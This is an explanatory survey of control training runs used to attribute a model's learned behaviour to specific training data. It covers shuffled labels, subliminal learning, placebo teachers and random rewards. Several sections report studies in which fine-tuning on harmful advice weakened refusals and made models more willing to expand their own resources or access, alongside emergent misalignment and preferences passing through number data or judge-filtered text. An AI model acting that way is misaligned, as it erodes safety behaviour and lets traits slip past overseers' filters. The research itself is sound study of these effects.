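# Negative control training runs: attributing a model's learned behavior to specific training data

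## What a control training run measures

A control training run repeats a language model's training with one part of the data changed and everything else kept the same. Researchers do this when they suspect that certain training data caused a notable behavior in a trained model, such as refusing fewer harmful requests or scoring higher on a test. The run that includes the suspect data is the treated run. If that data caused the behavior, the control run should not produce it. The control run is therefore a negative control, a term from biology and epidemiology.

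A control training run tests the inference that because a model shows behavior B after training on data D, D caused B. The usual evidence is a measurement of B before and after training. But training on D exposes the model to much more than the content that looks suspicious. The model also picks up a format for its answers, and its fluency and willingness to answer at all may shift. A harmless dataset with the same structure might have had the same effect.

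### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that the previous stage produced. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, which gives it most of its knowledge and general language ability, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models. Midtraining then uses a smaller, more specialized mix of data. The term has no standard definition, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training uses example answers, preferences or rewards to shape how the model responds. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion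 of midtraining, less than 2% as much.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small dataset. Much of it uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Instead of learning a full m × n update to a weight matrix, LoRA learns an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix and multiplies them, with r much smaller than m or n (*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, 2026). With m and n at 4,096 and r at 16, that is about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Instruction tuning with LoRA also tends to keep a model closer to its pretrained knowledge, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. If the treated run used LoRA, the control run must therefore use it too.

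A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the same dataset can yield different models under different seeds.

### Why before and after is not enough

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. The model's refusal rate on a set of clearly harmful requests fell from 87.1% to 62.3%, a drop of 24.8 points. Kaplan also fine-tuned the original model on correct answers to the same questions, and that version refused 78.6%. Against this control, the harmful content accounts for 16.3 points, about two thirds of the drop.

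The smaller drop after correct advice was within the noise, since the set had only 35 requests, but the drop was much larger in other tests. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the refusal rate of the version trained on correct advice was 31 points lower than the unmodified model's, and on Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 19 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety behavior of two models, so the effect does not require medical data.

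The same problem also inflates measured improvements. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training examples that restate a test question in other words. They split the reasoning benchmark MuSR in half and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 examples, 500 of them restatements of questions from the first half. Accuracy on the second half, whose questions they had not restated, rose from 51.2% to 68.9%. A control run on 10,000 clean examples reached 59.0%, so the restated questions contributed 9.9 points of the 17.7-point gain.

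Sometimes training the control barely changes the measurement. *Small edits, large models* (2026) describes a model whose perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a passage) on animal welfare text fell from 11.9 to 8.4 after fine-tuning on such text. The control, fine-tuned on unrelated text, had a perplexity of 12.4. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would have given nearly the right estimate of the animal welfare text's effect, but there was no way to know that without training the control.

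### The counterfactual effect

The comparison that matters is with a counterfactual: the model that would have resulted had the data been different and all else the same. Write B(D) for the rate at which a model trained on D shows the behavior, and D′ for the changed dataset. The counterfactual effect is

**E[B(D)] − E[B(D′)]**

where E is the average over seeds. This is the estimand, the exact quantity the experimenter wants to measure. To estimate it, one can train on both datasets with the first seed, then both with the second, and so on, take the difference within each pair and average the differences. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines the effects of other changes to training in the same way. How many pairs an experiment needs depends on how much models differ through seed alone.

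An average over seeds describes a training procedure. Explaining why one particular model misbehaves requires accounting for that model's own seed and data order. *MAGIC* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, called single-model attribution. Averaging the single-model results over many seeds gives the result for the training procedure.

The result of a control run also depends on how B is measured. Kaplan asked models whether they would take options that expanded their own resources or access, and compared a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice with a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning on, the harmful version gave the aligned answer only 1.2 points less often, a gap indistinguishable from zero. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points, even though each model's weights were unchanged. The first test alone would have supported the conclusion that three-quarters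 harmful data has no effect, which is badly wrong about the model.

Most of the ambiguity is in the choice of D′. One option is to delete the suspect examples from D, which gives an ablated dataset. This suits someone filtering data, who wants to know what would have happened if those examples had never been included. But deletion shrinks the dataset, so the control run either takes fewer training steps or repeats the remaining examples more often. If the entire fine-tuning set is deleted, the control is the base model (here, the model before fine-tuning), so a before-and-after comparison is a legitimate deletion experiment. However, it measures the effect of the whole fine-tuning run, which is rarely what people mean when they attribute a behavior to the content of the data.

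Replacing the suspect data with neutral data keeps the dataset size fixed and allows matched exposure, meaning the same amount, format, timing and repetition of training data in both runs. Spiesberger and colleagues did this when they swapped 500 ordinary examples for 500 restated test questions. The comparison then estimates the effect of the suspect examples beyond that of ordinary ones, and researchers have to judge which examples count as ordinary. School mathematics, for example, generally looks neutral, but not in a study of refusal. The control run's performance can also change during training and alter the measured difference. With another model, Olmo 3, part of the contaminated run's 11.4-point advantage arose because the clean run's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% late in training.

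A third choice is to replace the suspect data with its opposite, as Kaplan did with correct answers to the same medical questions. The match could hardly be closer. But the difference now combines whatever bad advice does with whatever good advice does. On the questions about resources and access, with reasoning off, the unmodified model gave the aligned answer 82.8% of the time, the correct-advice version 87.8% and the harmful-advice version 44.8%. Bad advice lowered the rate by 38 points relative to no fine-tuning and by 43 relative to good advice. (The five-point rise after good advice was marginal, and did not survive when Kaplan set aside replies that took no position.)

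Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the influence of a training example is undefined until the researcher has specified the behavior, the intervention on the data, and the training process that follows. They tested this on an image classifier simple enough for exact calculation. Removing examples and giving them extra weight produced different rankings of which examples mattered most, so two researchers could disagree without either making an error. The same ambiguity affects influence functions, which are formulas that estimate such effects without retraining.

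### Negative and positive controls

Laboratory scientists have long run experiments with a treatment's key ingredient removed or neutralized, or measured an outcome that the treatment should not affect. If an effect still appears, something else must have caused it. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularized the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. Suppose people who get a flu vaccine also have fewer broken bones. The vaccine does not prevent falls, so vaccinated people probably differ from unvaccinated people in some other way, and that difference may also explain part of the vaccine's apparent benefit against flu.

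A negative control in this sense is valid if it has no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study and shares the sources of bias that could distort the real comparison. OHDSI's *Chapter 18 Method Validity*, from a handbook on research with health records, treats both negative and positive controls as questions whose answer the researcher already knows. For a positive control, the answer is that an effect exists.

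Most of this carries over to training runs. A run on data without the suspect property corresponds to an exposure that should do nothing. Testing the treated model on something the data should not affect corresponds to the broken bones. Spiesberger and colleagues used a second benchmark, TrueDetective, for this, and Olmo 3's score on it stayed flat. But the score started near chance, so this is weak evidence, as they acknowledge. Kaplan's all-harmful dataset served as a positive control. Aligned answers on the resources-and-access questions fell by 12 points with reasoning on, so the test could detect a shift of that size.

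An epidemiologist usually cannot decide who gets exposed, and so worries about hidden causes of both exposure and disease. A researcher who trains models assigns the data, which mostly removes that worry. But a dataset with the suspect property also has a topic, length, format and style, which could affect the model's behavior. The condition about shared bias therefore becomes a requirement that the control data match the suspect data in these other properties. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Nearly every harmful dataset in the study has a control with the same prompts, domain and format, and those controls mostly produced shifts near zero. The control for insecure code was secure code written for different prompts. On one model it produced an average shift of 0.275, while no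 other control exceeded 0.090. The comparison cannot show whether the code or the change of prompts caused this.

A near-null result from a control run doesn't prove that the design is unbiased either. *Negative controls*, an earlier paper on the method's caveats, points out that such a result can come from two biases that cancel. For example, if a neutral dataset's format raised B and its content lowered it by the same amount, the control would stay at the base rate. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result, and that advice applies here unchanged.

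### Taught and elicited behavior

If the effect of D is real, the behavior may be taught, meaning the model learned it from D, or elicited, meaning it was already latent and training on D brought it out. The model's score before training does not distinguish the two. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and a missing one can look identical before fine-tuning.

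Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish the two by what a model can practically produce with a limited budget of samples and search. Elicitation makes behaviors within that reach more likely, and creation extends the reach. A large gain does not by itself show which happened. They consider reward training that penalizes the model for straying from its starting point. Ideally, such training multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(R/β) and then rescales it, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Raising a behavior from 2% to 20% multiplies its odds by about 12, which takes a reward advantage of 2.5β. Raising it to 20% from one in a million multiplies its odds by 250,000, which takes an advantage of 12.4β, and a model that learns only from its own samples would hardly ever produce the behavior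 and be rewarded for it.

The amount of information a model needs is a better clue. Donoway and colleagues define excess description length as the model's total prediction loss on the training examples, each measured just before the model learns from it, minus the loss the finished model would incur on the same number of fresh examples. The difference is roughly how much generalizable information the model absorbed, and its expected value is zero for random labels. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models and finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, and sometimes takes only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully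 fine-tuned one.

If D elicited B, then D caused B in the counterfactual sense, but many other datasets might have done the same. Deleting D also leaves the latent behavior in the model, where later fine-tuning could elicit it.

### An invented example

A company fine-tunes a model on customer-service transcripts, each a customer's message and an agent's reply. Afterwards the model often agrees with false statements, which is behavior B. The company suspects that its agents gave in exactly when customers were wrong, and that the model learned this rule. It trains two controls. One uses neutral transcripts with the same format and length. The other uses the suspect transcripts with the labels (here, the replies) shuffled, so that each message gets the reply to a different message. The rate of B is 2% in the base model, 20% after training on the suspect data, 12% after the neutral data and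 19% after the shuffled data. This example makes the generous assumption that the company averaged over enough seeds for a one-point difference to be meaningful.

| Comparison | Difference | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect data against base model | 18 points | This fine-tuning run raised B, for whatever reason |
| Neutral data against base model | 10 points | Fine-tuning in this format raises B without the suspect content |
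| Suspect data against neutral data | 8 points | Something specific to the suspect transcripts raises B further |
| Suspect data against shuffled data | 1 point | The correct pairing of message and reply adds almost nothing |
| Shuffled data against neutral data | 7 points | The suspect material raises B even with the pairing broken |

The training run as a whole made the model ten times as likely to agree with falsehoods, but less than half of that increase came from the transcripts' content. The results give the least support to the company's theory that the model learned a rule. The replies' agreeable tone, which is there whatever message they answer, fits the results better.

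There is another possible explanation. Shuffling also adds thousands of replies that do not fit their messages, and a model trained on those might agree with falsehoods because its replies no longer depend on what the customer wrote. The 19% would then match the 20% by coincidence. A further run on shuffled neutral transcripts would help test this. If B stayed near 12%, mismatched replies alone would be an unlikely cause. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), on training models to report what influenced their answers, includes controls for similar reasons. It compares its method with an untrained model and with a run on shuffled target statements, where shuffling keeps the format but breaks the link to the right answer.

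The base model already produced B 2% of the time. If every question had that same chance, a hundred samples would include B at least once about 87% of the time, so the model could produce B before the company trained it. Neutral transcripts were enough to raise the rate to 12%, which looks like elicitation. This also affects what the company should do, because correcting the pairing would barely help, and switching to the neutral transcripts would still leave B at six times its original rate.

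## Shuffled labels, resampled data and placebo teachers

When the company in the invented example shuffled its agents' replies, the model agreed with false statements almost as often as before. This kind of control keeps the form of the data but destroys the suspected signal. It needs no new text and comes close to perfect matched exposure, because the model trains on the same words in the same quantities.

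Building one starts with a guess about what carries the effect. The experimenter permutes that feature at random, lists everything the permutation leaves alone, and trains again from the same starting weights with the same settings. (In reinforcement learning, the counterpart is a run with random rewards.)

| Change to the data | What it preserves | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle labels across examples | Every input, and how often each label occurs | The pairing of input and label |
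| Shuffle items within each response | The items in each response, and its length | Their order |
| Shuffle items across all responses | How often each item occurs overall | Order, pairing with the prompt, and which items occur together |
| Draw every item at random from the observed frequencies | Roughly how often each item occurs | The same as shuffling across all responses |
| Swap frequencies between items | How uneven the frequencies are | All of that, and which items are common |

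An effect that depends on anything in the middle column will survive the change, so that list deserves as much care as the shuffle.

Shuffling also leaves some labels correct. If a fraction p of the examples has a given label, about p² of the whole dataset will have that label and keep it after a random permutation. Summed over the labels, that is a tenth of the data with ten equally common labels and half of it with two. These correct labels are harmless, because the shuffled labels no longer depend on the inputs. Making every label wrong in a two-label dataset would mean flipping them all, and the model could then learn the original rule in reverse.

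*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment with random labels. They assigned random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset with ten classes, and trained ordinary networks on them. The networks memorized the labels, reaching perfect accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. A good fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that the data contain a rule, so treated and control runs should be compared on new examples. Training on shuffled labels also still changes the weights, possibly a lot.

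### A shuffle that removed the effect

*Did the Model Use That?* introduces CREDIT, a method that trains a model to end each answer with a line stating whether the answer depended on information in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion. To determine the correct line, the researchers sample four more answers without the suggestion. They label the original answer as dependent on the suggestion if the model followed it but gives the same answer at most once without it, and as independent if the model gives that answer at least three times without it or never followed the suggestion. They drop the cases in between. They then add the correct line to the model's own response and fine-tune on the result.

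The control run gave each training example the final line of another example chosen at random. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on suggestions that mattered and the accuracy on those that did not, so guessing scores 0.50. Qwen3-8B scored 0.49 before training, 0.86 after CREDIT and 0.50 after training on the shuffled lines. The shuffled run therefore gained 0.01, compared with 0.37 for CREDIT, and the test set is far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.01 from zero.

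Training on shuffled labels still changed the model. Before training, it credited essentially none of the suggestions that had mattered. Afterwards, it credited 22% of them, but also 22% of the suggestions that had made no difference. It had learned to credit suggestions some of the time, whether or not they had mattered. A study that only measured how often models disclose a real influence would have recorded a 22-point improvement from meaningless labels.

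The control has a small flaw. A line that credits a suggestion also quotes the suggested answer, so shuffling whole lines must have left many examples quoting the answer to a different question. Shuffling only the verdicts and rewriting the lines to match would have avoided this. But the shuffled model answered the questions about as accurately as the untrained one, so the mismatched lines do not seem to have impaired its ability to answer.

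### Subliminal learning and its first controls

Shuffles are harder to interpret when nobody knows where the signal is. The main example is subliminal learning, described by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of every input) telling it, for example, to love owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything but numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favorite animal much more often than before.

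Fine-tuning on thousands of number lists might change a model's favorite animal for reasons unrelated to owls. The basic control is a student trained on numbers that the same model generated without the owl prompt. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) call these "control numbers" in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. The prompts are otherwise the same, so the control numbers have the same format and subject matter.

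Another control trains a different student on the same data. If the numbers contained a hint about owls that any model could pick up, a student from a different family should learn it too. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required teacher and student to share a base model, though later papers found exceptions. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model prompted to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used a permutation test against control students and also found transfer between different models, usually much weaker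 than within one model.

According to Tang and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues randomly shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its responses, which kept the full set of numbers but broke their order and their pairing with the prompts. Transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues later got the same result with Qwen and Gemma models. Both groups concluded that the preference was in the structure of the sequences, not in particular numbers.

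Hadley and Gultepe think the signal is so fragile because the owl prompt shifts the teacher's numbers through accidental connections in its weights, with no meaningful link between owls and any number. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If transfer relied on learned associations, such as a teacher that likes cats producing more nines because cats have nine lives, noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This is decent evidence that accidental connections play a part, but it does not show that they are the whole mechanism in an ordinary model.

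### Keeping only the frequencies

Tang and colleagues used small base models, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. They therefore created a preference by fine-tuning each teacher to complete sentences like "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal. They paired each treated student with a control student, trained with the same settings on numbers that the teacher model generated before it was fine-tuned. Transfer is the difference between the probabilities that the two students assign to the animal's name. Long training on numbers damaged general language ability similarly in both groups, but the control students did not acquire the preference, so the damage alone does not explain it.

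To make the resampled data, they took the first number from each of a teacher's 10,000 responses and counted how often each number occurred. Next they took responses from the untuned model, kept the prompts, format and length, and replaced every number with a random draw from the teacher's counts. No number in the new data depends on the prompt or on the numbers around it. The share of transfer that survives is

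**(p_resampled − p_control) / (p_real − p_control)**

where p is the average probability that students give to the animal. For dogs in Pythia-160M, p was 0.730 after training on the teacher's real sequences, 0.459 after resampled ones and 0.011 in the control students, so 62% of the transfer survived. Across four animals and three variants of Pythia-160M, the range was 40% to 92%. In four OLMo models with about a billion parameters, where the animal was the elephant, it was 5% to 36%.

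To test the resampling itself, the researchers ran a further control that swapped frequencies among numbers with the same digit count, so the distribution stayed equally uneven but favored different numbers. In five of six comparisons, transfer fell to near the control level. So the students were responding to particular numbers, which the earlier shuffles seemed to have ruled out.

Response length partly explains how both results can be right. The teachers' fine-tuning examples each ended after one word, which apparently taught them to stop early elsewhere too. In the dog experiment, the real responses averaged 1.0 to 1.2 numbers, while the resampled responses had about ten, so students trained on the resampled data got nearly ten times as many draws from the teacher's distribution. When Tang and colleagues cut the resampled responses to a single number, the surviving share for dogs fell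 from 62% to 29%. The 29% figure is the better estimate because it compares students trained on about the same number of draws.

A more basic problem with such short responses is that a single number has no order for a shuffle to destroy. The result provides little evidence about sequence structure if the treated data had almost none. Among twelve teachers that wrote somewhat longer responses (1.5 to 5 numbers on average), only 11% of the transfer remained after resampling, which is not far from the results of the earlier shuffles.

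But response length cannot explain everything, because the OLMo teachers with the strongest transfer also wrote mostly one number per response, and much less of their transfer survived than Pythia's. The surviving share also depended on how far pretraining had gone. With single-number responses, it was 63% for a copy of Pythia-160M saved after 125,000 training steps and 29% for the finished model at 143,000. When teachers and students from different stages were compared, most of this variation came from the teacher.

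Less of the transfer survived when Tang and colleagues drew from the numbers at all positions instead of only the first, with 32% against 41% at one stage of pretraining and 22% against 46% at another. A shuffle across all responses also mixes positions, so it may have hidden a signal concentrated at the start of each response, although nobody has tested this on the models in the earlier studies. Those models were also larger and instruction-tuned. On current evidence, number frequencies alone can transfer a good part of a preference in some small models, while in larger ones most of the transfer seems to require intact sequences.

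### Placebo teachers

Some forms of training have no fixed dataset to shuffle. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. For one such experiment, Tang and colleagues made teachers fond of bears by fine-tuning them on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how popular bears are. Since there is no fixed dataset to shuffle when the student is trained, the control has to change the teacher.

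Their placebo teacher is the same base model, fine-tuned with the same recipe on documents that name no animals. A placebo document has a neutral detail, such as a lighthouse on a hockey team's badge, where a bear document has a remark about bears. The researchers used a list of about 800 words and two AI judges to screen out any mention of animals. They kept around 8,000 of 60,000 documents, each matched to a bear document in genre, voice and length. Comparing students of the two teachers removes the effects of distillation and of fine-tuning the teacher on synthetic text. In the main experiments, every treated student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did.

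The treated students learned from less text than the controls, which probably weakened the effect. During training, a filter discarded any passage in which the student mentioned an animal. It removed about 25% of the treated students' passages and about 4% of the controls', because the treated students wrote about the animal more as they acquired the preference.

The transfer is also easier to explain here than with numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" at every position. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison drastically reduced transfer but did not eliminate it.

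A placebo teacher that never learned about animals cannot show whether the student acquires a preference for an animal or only a tendency to mention it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) addressed this with teachers prompted to hate the animal. They trained students on 100,000 number sequences per teacher, then asked the students which animal they loved. The original model named cats 8% of the time. Students of cat-loving teachers named them 42% of the time and students of cat-hating teachers 39%, so the students mostly picked up the topic rather than the teacher's attitude toward it.

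The result does not always hold. Students of the crimson-loving teacher named crimson as their favorite color 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of the crimson-hating teacher. When students of cat-hating teachers could name any animal they hated, one of the three said cats in 60% of its answers, while the other two almost never did. Still, most studies of subliminal learning have used only loving teachers, so the "preference" they measured could largely reflect the topic rather than the teacher's attitude toward it.

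### The dispute over LoRA

The same numbers can have a large effect or none depending on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 sequences at a range of LoRA ranks (r, which limits how complex the update can be). Transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, weaker at lower and higher ranks, and absent under full fine-tuning.

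They also found that the effect depended on using the same system prompt in testing as in training. At rank 32, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with and 12.9% under an empty one, against a baseline of 8.9%.

Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U, but it disappeared when they tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one in their version of LoRA. With separate tuning, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

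Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when given 500,000 sequences, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA. Extra passes over the same data did not make up for having fewer distinct sequences. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, the higher-rank students still showed less transfer than students that had made two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues think the common factor is regularization, meaning anything that pushes training toward simpler changes. A low rank does this, and they argue that a large supply of distinct examples does too. Explicit penalties on the size of the update also produced strong transfer in high-rank students that had barely shown any.

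At each rank, they reported results for the learning rate that gave the most transfer. That is the right choice for showing that transfer can happen, but it overstates what a typical user would see. When they instead chose the rate that gave the best predictions of unseen sequences from the teacher, cats and dolphins showed the same pattern, while owls and dogs transferred little at any rank.

Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning with only 10,000 sequences. The result depended on the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). AdamW, the usual choice, produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates, but plain stochastic gradient descent did, though less than LoRA. In the students that showed transfer, loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats, which means that the typical probability they gave to the correct next token fell by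 a factor of about 3 to 55.

Calling subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA is therefore too strong. The effect can occur without LoRA, but LoRA makes it much easier to get from a small dataset. In control runs, using the same settings throughout is correct for comparing two datasets but can be badly misleading for comparing two training methods. A null result from one configuration is also hard to trust, because full fine-tuning on 10,000 of these sequences would have made the data look harmless.

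### What it means when the effect survives

If a shuffle removes the effect, we can conclude that the signal was in whatever the shuffle broke only if the real data produce the effect under the same settings, as a positive control, and the shuffled data could have shown the effect had the signal survived. Tang and colleagues found that one resampled number followed by nine ordinary ones transferred less than the resampled number alone, because the signal was still there but diluted. The effect can also fade before it is measured. In two of the OLMo experiments, transfer from the real sequences held steady, but transfer from resampled sequences peaked after three to five passes through the data and had fallen most of the way back to the control level by eight to ten, so a single measurement at the end would have missed most of it.

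An effect that survives a shuffle is easier to misread. The shuffle may have left the signal in place, so the effect's survival doesn't show that the content of the data didn't matter. If the shuffled run shows more of the effect than a run on data that never had the signal, such as control numbers or the customer-service company's neutral transcripts, then something the shuffle preserved is probably responsible, and the next control should disrupt it. Tang and colleagues did this when they resampled the numbers and then swapped the frequencies.

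Filtering can fail in the same way. In phantom transfer, a relative of subliminal learning, the teacher answers ordinary requests, and an AI judge that has been told the teacher's preference removes every answer it thinks hints at it. Students still acquire the preference, apparently through a hidden channel. Feng and colleagues examined one such dataset, from a teacher with a preference for Catholicism. About one answer in two hundred contained a word like "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A different judge rejected about half of a sample of those answers and only 2% of the others. When they generated the dataset again and filtered it with the new judge, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often. This result comes from a single seed, but it suggests that much of the "hidden" signal was ordinary text that the first judge had missed.

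## Random rewards as a control in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates its own training data. It samples several answers to a question, and a checker scores each one, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because this data has no fixed labels to shuffle, a control run randomizes the scores instead.

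Most of the experiments on this use GRPO, a training method that compares each answer with the others in its group:

**A = (r − r̄) / s**

Here r is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

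### From correct rewards to random ones

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, with five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems.

| Reward | An answer scores 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority-vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
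| Format-only | It puts anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 |
| Random | A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Deliberately wrong | It matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |

The majority-vote reward needs no answer key, the format-only reward doesn't depend on the mathematics, and the random reward doesn't depend on the answer. The reward based on deliberately wrong labels is a worse control than the random one. To get wrong labels, the researchers kept only the questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong, so this run used different questions from the others. They also suspect that many of the wrong answers were close to correct and followed largely correct reasoning.

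Random rewards have no such problem. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, proved that if the coin flips are independent of everything else, and no other training decision uses the checker, then replacing the checker with any other would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged. The rewards therefore cannot tell the model which answers are right. (Choosing the best of several runs by its test score would let that information back in.)

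GRPO compares answers within a group, so if most of the randomly rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized ones are too. The high share of correct answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why random rewards raise accuracy. The gain barely depends on the probability of a reward. Rewarding answers with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, with 16 answers per question, about 98% of the groups contain no reward, so the model learns nothing from them. When Shao and colleagues set the probability to zero, accuracy did not change, as expected.

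The effect did not carry over to other model families. Random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and OLMo2 improved significantly only with correct rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with all four non-random rewards, including the deliberately wrong one.

### Clipping that amplifies existing habits

Shao and colleagues proposed that GRPO strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a useful habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

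If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. In a more direct test, the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so amplifying this habit would not help every model.

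Code explains only part of the gains. The researchers also tried withholding the rewards from any answer that contained Python. This eliminated the gain from the format-only reward, but the deliberately wrong reward still raised MATH-500 scores as much as before.

The proposed cause of the amplification is clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers. Once a token has become 20% more likely than it was at the start of the batch, rewards stop pushing it up, and once it has become 20% less likely, penalties stop pushing it down. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average inside this range, but outside it only the push back toward the range remains.

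The upper limit of the clipping range can be out of reach for a common token. A token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the limit, so it never receives the extra downward push, whereas a token with probability 0.02 receives it at 0.024. On this account, clipping gradually favors tokens the model was already likely to write.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no meaningful improvement on average across seeds, although a few runs still reached high accuracy. Two of their three methods for removing clipping also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, so those runs were poorly matched to the clipped ones.

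Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Runs with clipping sometimes declined, and runs without it often improved, which shows that a model can improve without clipping. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which affected at most 0.2% of tokens. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because under random rewards the unclipped part pushes in no consistent direction, so a much smaller but steady push from clipping could still matter over many steps.

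The two groups may disagree because they used different prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is extremely sensitive to its prompt. Shao and colleagues found that adding a paragraph of Latin placeholder text raised the untrained model's accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the score that the starting model gets with ordinary prompting. By that standard, much of the measured gain comes from a poor starting score.

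### Benchmark contamination

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8%. Qwen's continuation also contained the right answer 53.6% of the time, although the prompt included only part of the problem. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, neither model completed any of the problems. Qwen had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining, so random rewards might be helping it recall answers.

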